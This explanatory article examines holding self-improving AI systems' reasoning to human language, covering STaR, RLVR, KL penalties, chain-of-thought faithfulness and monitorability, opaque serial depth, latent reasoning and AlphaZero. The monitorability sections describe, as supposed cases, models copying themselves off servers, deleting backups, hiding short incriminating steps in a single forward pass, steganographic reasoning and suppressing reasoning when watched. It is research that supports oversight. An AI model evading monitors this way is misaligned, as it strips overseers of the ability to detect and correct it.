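# Keeping self-improving AI systems reasoning in human language: what it makes auditable and what it costs in capability

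## What it means to hold a self-improving system to human language

A self-improving AI system learns from material that it has produced itself. A chess program can play against a copy of itself and learn from who won. A language model can write out solutions to mathematics problems and learn from the ones that turn out right. In neither case do people have to supply examples of good play or good reasoning, only a way of telling success from failure. The drawback is that a system which finds its own methods may end up working in a way that nobody can follow. Some developers therefore constrain more than the result: they hold the system's intermediate reasoning close to ordinary human language, so that a person or another program can read it. "Natural-language regularisation" is a descriptive label for the measures that do this, not an established technical name. (Regularisation, in machine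 learning, means adding a constraint or a penalty that stops a model from pursuing its training objective too freely.)

Language models process and produce text in tokens, units that are usually a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce one token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms long lists of numbers and passes them to the next. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one token and appends it to the text, then runs the next forward pass on the longer text.

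A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. The paper calls such text "pre-interpreted" because it already comes in sentences, unlike the numbers inside the model's layers.

### A model that learns addition from its own working

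In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a small, clear case of self-improvement. They started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, which got fewer than 1% of two-digit additions right even after seeing worked examples. In each round they gave the model 10,000 sums and had it write out the columns and carries before the answer. They kept only the solutions whose final sum was correct, trained the original model on them, and used the resulting model for the next round. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums right, on numbers of one to five digits. A baseline trained on 10,000 sums without written working reached 76.3%. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) describes models that learned to add numbers of up to 29 digits from their own written solutions, and warns that in less objective subjects such a loop may amplify errors the model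 already has.

This is related to self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself or generating tasks for them. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which learned board games this way. Zelikman and colleagues were inspired by a self-play method called expert iteration, and *Quiet-STaR* (2024) also treats training on a model's own reasoning as an extension of the self-play literature. The similarity is loose because the adder has no opponent, but in both cases the system makes its own training data and a fixed rule scores it.

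The general form of the adder's training now goes by the name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs which earned a reward become more probable. In RLVR the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. For a problem x and a response y, the reward is

v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is not.

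The Tulu 3 team set α to 10 and used math problems and instructions that a program can check were followed. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their filter has much the same effect, because a reward of one or zero removes the training signal from every solution that ends in a wrong answer.

The response y contains both the working and the answer, but v depends only on the answer. Suppose the adder faces 47 + 38. In one attempt it writes that 7 plus 8 is 15, puts down 5, carries 1, and arrives at 85. In another it writes a string of letters and digits that no reader can understand, and also arrives at 85. Both attempts earn 10. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that under purely outcome-based training, the only pressure on the reasoning is to help the model reach a correct answer.

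In the addition task, a wrong column nearly always led to a wrong sum, so checking the answer also filtered out bad working. The check was less effective on commonsense questions with five options, where a blind guess is right about one time in five and any bad reasoning behind it passes too. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied solutions, more right answers with wrong working got through. The addition model's written columns came to "diverge into meaninglessness", and the model stopped improving. So when this small model's working became unreadable, it also stopped being useful. A stronger system would be a harder case if it got the answers right with working that no person could follow, because the reward would then reinforce that working.

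### Five ways of holding reasoning to language

Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a single forward pass. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that this architecture forces any sufficiently long chain of serial steps to pass through the chain of thought at some point. A model might add 7 + 8 in one pass, but it would probably have to write down intermediate steps for a sum with forty carries.

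The architecture doesn't determine what the tokens mean. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use words in senses nobody can decode, and they base their confidence on a "natural language prior", the habit of using words as people do that a model learns from its initial training on human text. A model can also do short reasoning within a single pass, without writing it out. The constraint weakens or vanishes if developers change the architecture, for example by running some layers several times before each token (recurrent depth) or by passing vectors forward instead of words.

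Developers can strengthen the habit with a first stage of training on readable solutions. Zelikman and colleagues started from ten worked examples for each length of number. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a larger version, a "cold start" in which the company trained its model on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking before reinforcement learning. Such a stage sets only the starting point for later training. In the STaR experiments, the model's reasoning grew less like the initial examples over successive rounds. Leaving those examples in the prompt seemed to reduce the drift a good deal, and Zelikman and colleagues recommend doing so where a consistent style matters.

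The starting point can also affect how far a model improves, and in one study human-like reasoning helped. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and Singh (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two open model families, Qwen and Llama. Qwen already checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and reasoned backwards from the goal, as human experts do. Llama at first did not, and it improved less. After the researchers trained Llama further on mathematical text filtered to bring out these habits, it matched Qwen's progress.

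A KL penalty acts throughout training instead of only at the start. It charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, which learned to write mostly from human text. If π is the model in training and π₀ the reference, *Tulu 3* gives the quantity to maximise as

v(x, y) − β · KL( π(y | x) ‖ π₀(y | x) ),

averaged over the responses that π writes. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models write alike and grows as π comes to favour texts that the reference finds improbable. The number β sets the price.

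How tightly this penalty constrains the model depends on β, the size of the reward and the length of the working. The smaller of the final Tulu 3 models, with eight billion parameters, was trained with β = 0.05 and a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so the penalty would cancel the whole reward only at a log-ratio of 200. Over 100 tokens of working, tokens would have to be on average about seven times as probable under the trained model as under the reference to reach that ratio, which leaves plenty of room for odd habits. Over 1,000 tokens, the figure falls to about 1.2 times, and the same β constrains the model fairly tightly.

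The penalty also keeps the model close only to the reference. If the reference readily writes misleading explanations, the trained model may write them without being penalized. The reference may also change during training. DeepSeek-AI set the penalty's coefficient at 0.001 and trained the first of its two models for 10,400 steps, replacing the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Such a penalty limits how fast the model drifts between replacements, but it doesn't keep the model close to human text over the whole run.

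Some of what a model gains by moving freely away from its starting point is a narrow fit to the training problems, so not everything the penalty prevents is lost capability. Tulu 3 reports that lowering β moved the model further from its starting point and typically reduced its average score over a broad set of tests, though one comparison went the other way.

DeepSeek-AI also used a language-consistency reward, because an earlier version of its model had mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The reward is a simple share:

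language reward = (words of the chain of thought in the target language) ÷ (all words of the chain of thought).

If the target language is English and 30 words of a 200-word chain of thought are in Chinese, the chain scores 0.85, the share of its words in English. The trainers add this score to the reward for the answer. Counting words takes little computation and doesn't require a judge that the model might learn to exploit. But the score only constrains vocabulary, so English words in scrambled order score 1, as does a private code made of English words.

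A reward for legibility would be closer to what people want, because it would score how well a reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric that could supply such a score. A second language model grades the text from 0, for gibberish or text in a different language from the prompt, to 4, for text in the prompt's language that is easy to follow throughout. The Google DeepMind team offers the rubric as a measurement for developers to track, not as a training reward. Training on it would reward readable text whether or not the text was true, since confused or mistaken reasoning gets full marks as long as a person can follow it.

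Korbak and colleagues count training a model to reason in a certain style as direct supervision of its chain of thought, which they warn may make the text a less faithful account of how the model decides. A model rewarded for readable reasoning can learn to produce it regardless of what else it computes. They also think that supervising the reasoning could make models reason more safely, and they do not settle which effect matters more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) examines a more ambitious goal, further training aimed at monitorability itself.

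### Legible, faithful, monitorable

All five measures act on text, and readable text can be inadequate for auditing in more than one way. Legibility is how easily a person can follow a piece of reasoning, and a reader can judge this from the text alone. Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes what the step says and that encoding helps to cause the output. Monitorability is how well a particular observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what the observer gets to see, so the same text can be enough for a strong monitor but not for a weak one.

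The adder shows how a text can be legible but unfaithful. When the model failed a problem, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer into the prompt and asked for the working again, a step they call rationalisation. Suppose the prompt already contains 85, and the model writes that 7 plus 8 is 15, puts down 5, carries 1, adds 4 and 3 and 1 to get 8, and concludes that the sum is 85. Every line is easy to follow, but if the model copied the 85 and filled in the columns to match, the text gives a false account of where the answer came from. The researchers then trained the model on such solutions with the hint deleted, as though it had worked them out unaided. A reader can check the arithmetic from the text but can't tell from it whether the model copied its answer.

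Text can also be unfaithful when the model hasn't worked backwards from a settled answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other kinds of case. In one, the model needs to write tokens in order to compute, but the words don't describe the computation. In the other, steganography, the choice or order of innocent-looking words carries the real content.

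Faithfulness is hard to establish because, as Emmons and colleagues note, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Researchers instead infer it from behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adopts a method in which a predictor sees the model's answer and reasoning on one question, then guesses the model's answer to a slightly altered question. Reasoning that improves the guess counts as more faithful. To test monitorability, the same paper changes the input in a way that shifts the model's answer, then checks whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can detect the influence. The monitorability test demands less of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that no chain of thought could or should record every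 detail of a computation, and that the fair question is whether a reader can identify the key factors.

A good result on one of these properties does not imply a good result on another. Li and colleagues had a model analyse computer code for security flaws, and found a direction in its internal activity associated with the step of identifying a flaw. Blocking that direction changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the stated step affected the verdict. They then gave a jury of three language models the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer. The jury graded the analyses with 42% accuracy, when always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. It unanimously accepted an argument about a memory overflow that human experts rejected as technically wrong. Two human experts with the same materials agreed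 with each other moderately well, so the poor grading was due largely to the jury rather than the materials.

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell which sentences in a model's reasoning affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from successive points in its reasoning on a geometry problem and recorded how often it reached its original, correct answer. Two similar sentences in that reasoning proposed checking for a mistake. The first made no difference, but the second led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

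### What the evidence has to settle

Two questions follow. The first is whether a self-improving system held to human language stays auditable, meaning that a reader can still detect what matters after heavy training for results, including things the model would benefit from hiding. The second is how much capability the constraint takes away, measured as lost accuracy or as the extra computation needed to recover it.

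There is a serious case that keeping a self-improving system's reasoning in human language would greatly limit its capability. DeepSeek-AI argues that training a model to replicate human thought caps its performance at the level of the human examples and rules out better, non-human ways of reasoning. In *Generative AI Act II*, Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025) say recent reasoning models show something like AlphaGo's "Move 37", a Go move that went against human intuition and worked. Results from STaR, Llama and Tulu 3 give some reason to doubt that abandoning human habits always improves performance, though they come from small or mid-sized models and from tasks people already know how to do.

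The amount of capability a system loses by reasoning in human language also affects whether it stays auditable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, calls the view into a model's reasoning fragile and warns that technical and commercial pressures could end it. The more capability developers lose by keeping reasoning readable, the more reason each has to give up readability before its competitors do.

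Evidence on the two questions comes from theory about what Transformers can compute without writing out intermediate steps, from self-play in games, and from training experiments that add or remove a language constraint. Researchers have also built systems that reason outside language, tested how much monitors can learn from written reasoning, and observed frontier models now in use.

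## Theory: why written reasoning can be audited and why optimisation may abandon it

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's chain of thought might be worth monitoring. One is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though later training could remove that tendency and a model might suppress it if it detected that its reasoning was being read. The stronger reason is that on hard enough tasks, a model can't reach the answer without writing down steps.

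The gravest harms an AI system could do, such as copying itself out of a company's servers unnoticed, require planning. Planning needs working memory, somewhere to hold the result of one step for use in the next. A plan too long for one forward pass has to go through written tokens, and the natural language prior makes those tokens readable by default. A monitor therefore has a chance to catch the plan before the model carries it out.

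Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms need long reasoning. An agent that already has permission to delete a company's backups could do it without much thought, and such cases will become more common as people trust AI systems with more. The argument also implies only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. A model could write out the difficult but innocent parts of a task and do the incriminating part, if it is short, in a single forward pass, without writing it down.

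### What a Transformer can compute without writing

A player sees five cups in a row, hears a long list of rearrangements, and has to give the final order. A person would keep track of the order after every move. A network with a fixed number of layers has to combine all the moves in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps help with problems like this, measuring the number of steps against the length of the input, n. With no written steps, a Transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. The cup game almost certainly lies outside TC⁰, and so does checking whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets.

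| Written steps | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most a little more; a later proof by other researchers found no gain beyond TC⁰ |
| About n | Every task that needs only a fixed number of memory states, including the cup game |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

As the last row shows, a Transformer given enough written steps can do anything a computer can do in polynomial time. Requiring a model to write its serial reasoning in tokens therefore doesn't put any efficiently solvable problem out of reach. The practical limit on capability is the number of steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would often be impractical.

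The claims about what Transformers can't do depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. For the claims about what they can do, the results show that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised Transformer, but training might not find them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies how a trained model performs without its reasoning. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. It then proves that if a model's finished chain of thought is replaced with text that ignores its content, such as filler or a copy of the question, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. This is because adding filler and then answering takes a fixed number of shallow stages, which together still have fixed depth.

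For one version of the cup game, the ceiling on accuracy for long lists is no better than a blind guess. But small Transformers trained to write out the running order solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased the written order before the models answered, accuracy fell to chance.

They also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence that written reasoning is necessary, because nobody knows the best accuracy possible without it on those problems. The models had also learned to depend on written reasoning, so a model trained to answer at once might lose less. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing all the reasoning, but shuffling the sentences didn't lower it. He and colleagues explain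 that a single pass can still pick the answer out of shuffled sentences. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could have worked out the answer without writing the steps.

None of these theorems requires the written steps to be readable, so a private code that tracked the cups would work as well as English.

### How much reasoning fits into one pass

The impossibility results assume that the input can grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. Real models have dozens of layers and inputs of limited length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how large an input a given number of layers can handle. For the map problem, their construction needs 18 layers plus two more for every doubling of the number of points. A model with 32 layers could handle 128 points without writing anything, and one with 80 layers could handle 2.1 billion.

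The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as workspace, or about two million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, which makes the second figure less impressive. The researchers' training experiments are a better guide to practice. The researchers trained models with 6 to 24 layers on the cup game and found that each doubling of the list's length took about 4.8 more layers.

Running a small block of layers about log n times solves the map problem, but writing about log n tokens very probably doesn't. So a developer who wants more serial reasoning with little extra compute has a theoretical reason to add recurrent depth, which would weaken the necessity argument. But if another standard conjecture holds, depth that grows only this slowly is still too little for some problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A model would still have to write out intermediate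 steps to solve those.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the length of unwritten reasoning by opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a system can perform between one readable point and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they put this depth at no more than 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. These operations are much smaller than reasoning steps, since just adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten of them in a row.

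A model with 27 times the parameters thus has only about 2.6 times the depth. Depth also grows slowly with the length of the text, but a change of architecture can raise it quickly. If recurrent layers carry numbers from one token's position to the next, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the model passes itself vectors that nobody can read, each vector adds the depth of another full pass. An unreadable memory that persists between tasks removes the limit.

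The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and revises it over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts are counted as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are counted as readable.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more specific rule for what counts. A token qualifies if the model first learned to produce it from human-understandable material, and if developers haven't added new symbols or vectors to the possible outputs or changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. A developer can apply this rule before training begins. By this measure, the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years. OpenAI's chief scientist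 has said that the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth.

By design, the rule does not account for ordinary reinforcement learning, even when that training makes the text illegible. A low score therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that started out as human language, though a person may no longer be able to read them.

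### What vectors can hold that words can't

Supporters of latent reasoning, also called neuralese, point out that a token can carry little information. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits, about 7,700 times as much.

*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, makes this kind of comparison. In the version quoted in *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a token carries roughly one number's worth of information, while internal vectors contain several thousand numbers. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain lets its AI agents pass such vectors back to themselves in 2027, the same year the agents take over most of its research.

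The usable difference is far smaller than 7,700 to 1. Rounding errors would disrupt a model that reacted to every bit of a vector, so in practice it can use only distinctions large enough to survive them. The vector is also computed from the text so far, so it saves the model some recomputation but contains no fact about the problem that the model couldn't work out again from that text. An ordinary Transformer already keeps some information after each token, because later passes can attend to the vectors from earlier positions. It lacks only a direct route from late layers back to early ones. If one token holds too little information, the model can write more tokens.

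Some of the extra room is useful all the same. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved this for a version of the map problem in which the model has to say which of two points a traveller can reach from a given start. Their Transformer has two layers and feeds its final vector straight back in as the next input, as in a method called Coconut. Each point has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. Suppose one-way streets lead from A to B, from A to C and from B to D. Starting from A, the model's successive vectors are

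t₀ = u(A)

t₁ = [u(A) + u(B) + u(C)] / √3

t₂ = [u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + u(D)] / 2.

At each step, the model compares its current vector with the starting point of every street. Where they match, it adds the street's end point to the vector. After enough steps, the vector includes every reachable point, and the model checks which of the two candidates is in it. A model that writes one word at a time would have to choose between B and C, and might need to come back for the other.

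The number of vectors needed is about the diameter of the map, meaning the longest of the shortest routes between its points. For a map with n points, the best known method for a fixed-depth Transformer that writes words needs on the order of n² steps. With 1,000 points and a diameter of 10, that is about ten vectors compared with about a million written steps. But nobody has proved that writing must take that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Their proof also uses vectors that grow with the number of points, so a bigger map needs a wider model.

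They trained a small model of this kind on problems three or four links long, and it got nearly all of them right. A model of the same size that wrote its steps in words got about 75%, where guessing would give 50%, and one with 12 layers got 83%. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) partly explains how training produces this solution. In a simplified model, the preference for any one local link stays limited during training, so the model retains several possible routes.

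Vectors like these can sometimes be read. Zhu and colleagues compared the model's vectors with those of the individual points and found the strongest matches among the points within reach, as their proof predicted. These matches let a researcher see roughly which routes a model this small is considering. A large model wouldn't come with such a convenient set of vectors for comparison.

### Why rewards can favour unreadable reasoning

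Whether people can read the steps that a model has to write depends on how much it still writes like people after training for correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues judge that human text has so far shaped chains of thought more than such training has, but think this could change if developers do much more of it.

A KL penalty weighs the reward against that habit, and a short derivation gives its exact effect. Let r(y) be the reward for a text y, π₀ the reference model and q any candidate for the trained model. Training tries to maximise

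J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / π₀(y)].

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then dividing by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y) / π₀(y)] + β log Z. Putting this into the first formula leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ π\*).

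The first term is the same for every q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that the formula for π\* is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with β acting as the temperature.

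For two strategies, the constant Z cancels:

odds after training = odds under the reference × exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose a readable strategy earns an average reward of 0.80 and has a reference probability of 0.99. An unreadable one earns 0.90 and has a reference probability of 0.01. With β = 0.1, the exponential factor is e, about 2.7, and the unreadable strategy ends up with a probability of about 2.7%. With β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its probability is 99.6%. The two strategies are equally likely when β is about 0.022.

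So a modest change in the penalty can turn a model that almost always reasons readably into one that almost never does. The result also depends on how unlikely the unreadable strategy was in the reference model. A private code that the reference model would produce once in 10²⁰ attempts needs a factor of 10²⁰ to become as likely as readable reasoning, and with the same difference in reward that happens only when β is below about 0.0022. If the two strategies earn the same reward, the factor is one and the odds stay as they were in the reference model. Optimisation therefore doesn't make an unreadable strategy more likely relative to a readable one that already gets everything right.

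Without a penalty, nothing in the objective protects readable reasoning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a narrow set of outputs, and that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model can lose most of the reference model's variety when the penalty's weight, β, is very small.

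The danger grows when a system improves in rounds, each using the previous round's model as its reference, much as in DeepSeek-AI's training. Each round multiplies the odds of the unreadable strategy by the same exponential factor. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β/k. In the worked case with β = 0.1, the probability of the unreadable strategy would reach about 35% after four rounds, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten.

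Real training rarely reaches the optimum in each round, so the drift should be slower than this. In that paper's experiments, replacing the reference and lowering β had similar effects on the reward the model was trained on, but replacing the reference did better on the true goal. The formula for the optimum can't explain this difference.

### Why a constraint can still help

A constraint can't raise the highest reward available, because every option it allows is also available without it. In the worked case, an unconstrained model could earn 0.90 by always using the unreadable strategy, while the optimum with β = 0.1 earns about 0.803.

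But training is finite, so a model may never learn that an unreadable strategy is better. Suppose the rewards of 0.80 and 0.90 are success rates. By a rough calculation, it takes about 36 tries of the unreadable strategy to tell that it is better. The model uses it once in 100 attempts, so this would take about 3,600 attempts. If the model used it once in a million attempts, it would take 36 million. A penalty that rules out a strategy the model would never have found does not make the model less capable. Staying close to human reasoning may also help the model succeed often enough to learn, which fits Gandhi, Chakravarthy and Singh's finding that Llama improved more once it had picked up human-like habits.

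The reward may also be wrong, and then the highest reward doesn't mean the best performance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with a checker that makes mistakes. If the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, training without a KL penalty ends with a model that is always wrong. Any KL penalty prevents that outcome, although a very small one leaves the model wrong nearly all the time. Here the penalty improves real performance by keeping the model from fully exploiting a bad reward.

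### Should AI systems think in human language at all?

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think human language is unlikely to be the best medium for thought. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that systems learning from their own experience could discover more efficient media, such as continuous computation. They also warn that a system trained to imitate human reasoning will inherit human mistakes. For example, a system trained on the physics of 300 years ago might have reasoned in Newtonian terms and would have needed experiments to get beyond them.

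The theory gives some support to the claim about efficiency, since extra depth and continuous vectors can save many written steps on certain problems. The point about inherited mistakes is a good argument for learning from the world, but a weaker one for giving up language. The physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics also relied on experiments, and they set out their reasoning in words and equations that other physicists could check.

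Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, object to the goal of autonomous self-improvement itself. They note that systems trained on their own output can drift away from human reasoning "without strong priors", and they quote Silver and Sutton's admission that learning from experience "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene". They want developers to build AI systems that do research with people instead, from choosing the problem to analysing the results. They expect this to be safer and faster, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things.

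If Weston and Foerster are right, readable reasoning is useful for more than auditing, since people can correct or build on only what they can follow. A reader's comment on *13 arguments about a transition to neuralese AIs* makes a similar point, that a legible chain of thought may itself increase capability. However, Weston and Foerster offer no experiment to show that working with people is faster, and they expect AI systems to overtake people in more and more areas. The benefit would shrink as people had less to contribute, and it could be smallest in fields where a fixed rule is enough to determine success, as in a board game.

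## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: strength without human examples

Go is such a field. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves of human experts, then let it improve through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random moves and learned only by playing itself.

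### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in the current position and the seven before it. It outputs a probability for every possible move and a number v that estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

At first the network's weights are random, so both outputs are worthless. The search improves on them by looking ahead. For each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet, asks the network to evaluate that position, and uses the answer to update the average value of every move along the line. At each step it picks the move with the highest value of

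Q + k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total is the number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and the constant k controls how widely the search explores.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 5%, and spreads the rest so thinly over hundreds of other moves that the search never tries them. After 25 simulations, the search has tried A 24 times, with an average value of 0.1, and B once, with a value of 0.4. If k is 1, A scores 0.22 and B scores about 0.53, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays above A's, B might end up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits and A the other 400. The search has then replaced the network's initial probabilities with better ones, 25% for A and 75% for B.

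The program chooses its moves from these visit counts and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, which gives a result z of 1 or −1 for each position, depending on whether the player to move went on to win. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ s(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a and s(a) is the share of visits that the search gave it. (The full formula also has a small charge on large weights.) The first part is small when the network predicted the result well, and the second is smallest when its probabilities match those of the search. In the example, the second part falls from about 2.37 to 0.56 as the network moves from its own guess to the 25% and 75% that the search arrived at. The improved network makes the next search stronger, the stronger search provides better targets, and the loop repeats.

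In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself. A newly trained network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 test games. The first version of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days.

RLVR gives a language model one score for a whole solution, whereas AlphaGo Zero gets a target for every move and the result at the end of the game. Neither the targets nor the result comes from human play. DeepMind did supply the exact rules, which the search used to work out the position after any sequence of moves. It also supplied the facts that the board is a grid and that rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the game.

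### Predicting human moves and beating human players

Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict moves from games on an online Go server, to find out what human games would have added. When tested on professional games, the human-trained network picked the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-trained one. Yet the self-trained player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

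So being better at predicting good players' moves did not make the network better at playing. But the self-trained network still matched professionals' moves about half the time, even though a Go position often has hundreds of legal moves. A larger version that trained for 40 days matched them slightly more often, 51.3% of the time. The two versions differed in size as well as training time, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of longer training, but it gives no sign that longer self-play was taking the program further from human moves.

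After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of that match, and won all of them. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised processors and its opponent on 48. The new program also had a better network design, so the result doesn't measure only how much human examples had held AlphaGo back, though it is often taken that way. In separate tests on identical training data, two changes to the architecture each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

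AlphaGo Master is a fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same learning algorithm and architecture, but DeepMind started its training from human games and gave it some hand-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11. Human knowledge may have held AlphaGo Master back, though the match doesn't show whether the human games or the hand-designed features would be responsible.

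AlphaGo Master had also beaten top human professionals in all 60 of its online games against them. It started from human games, but self-play then took it beyond the human level. "Move 37", which Xia and colleagues use to illustrate non-human insight, came from the AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol, which had also begun by imitating people. Silver and colleagues warn that human data may impose a ceiling on systems trained to copy it. That is plausible for a system that only imitates, but their own programs are evidence that the ceiling is much higher, or gone, once a system that started from human examples goes on to learn from results.

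### AlphaZero against Stockfish

DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) describes the new program, AlphaZero. It updated one network continually, without requiring a new version to win a test match first, and used the same architecture and most of the same settings for all three games. Training for chess took about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games.

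AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer chess championship. Strong players and programmers had spent years refining the rules Stockfish used to judge positions. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the other 839.

AlphaZero won an earlier 100-game match with 28 wins and 72 draws, but the playing conditions drew criticism, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The 2018 tests addressed some of that criticism. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of opening moves, and it won matches that started from common human openings. The hardware still can't be made equal, because Stockfish was designed for ordinary processors and could not use AlphaZero's.

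AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero made up the difference by using its network to concentrate the search on promising lines, an approach they call arguably more humanlike. Nobody can directly read the learned judgment that lets the program ignore most moves.

### New moves and old knowledge

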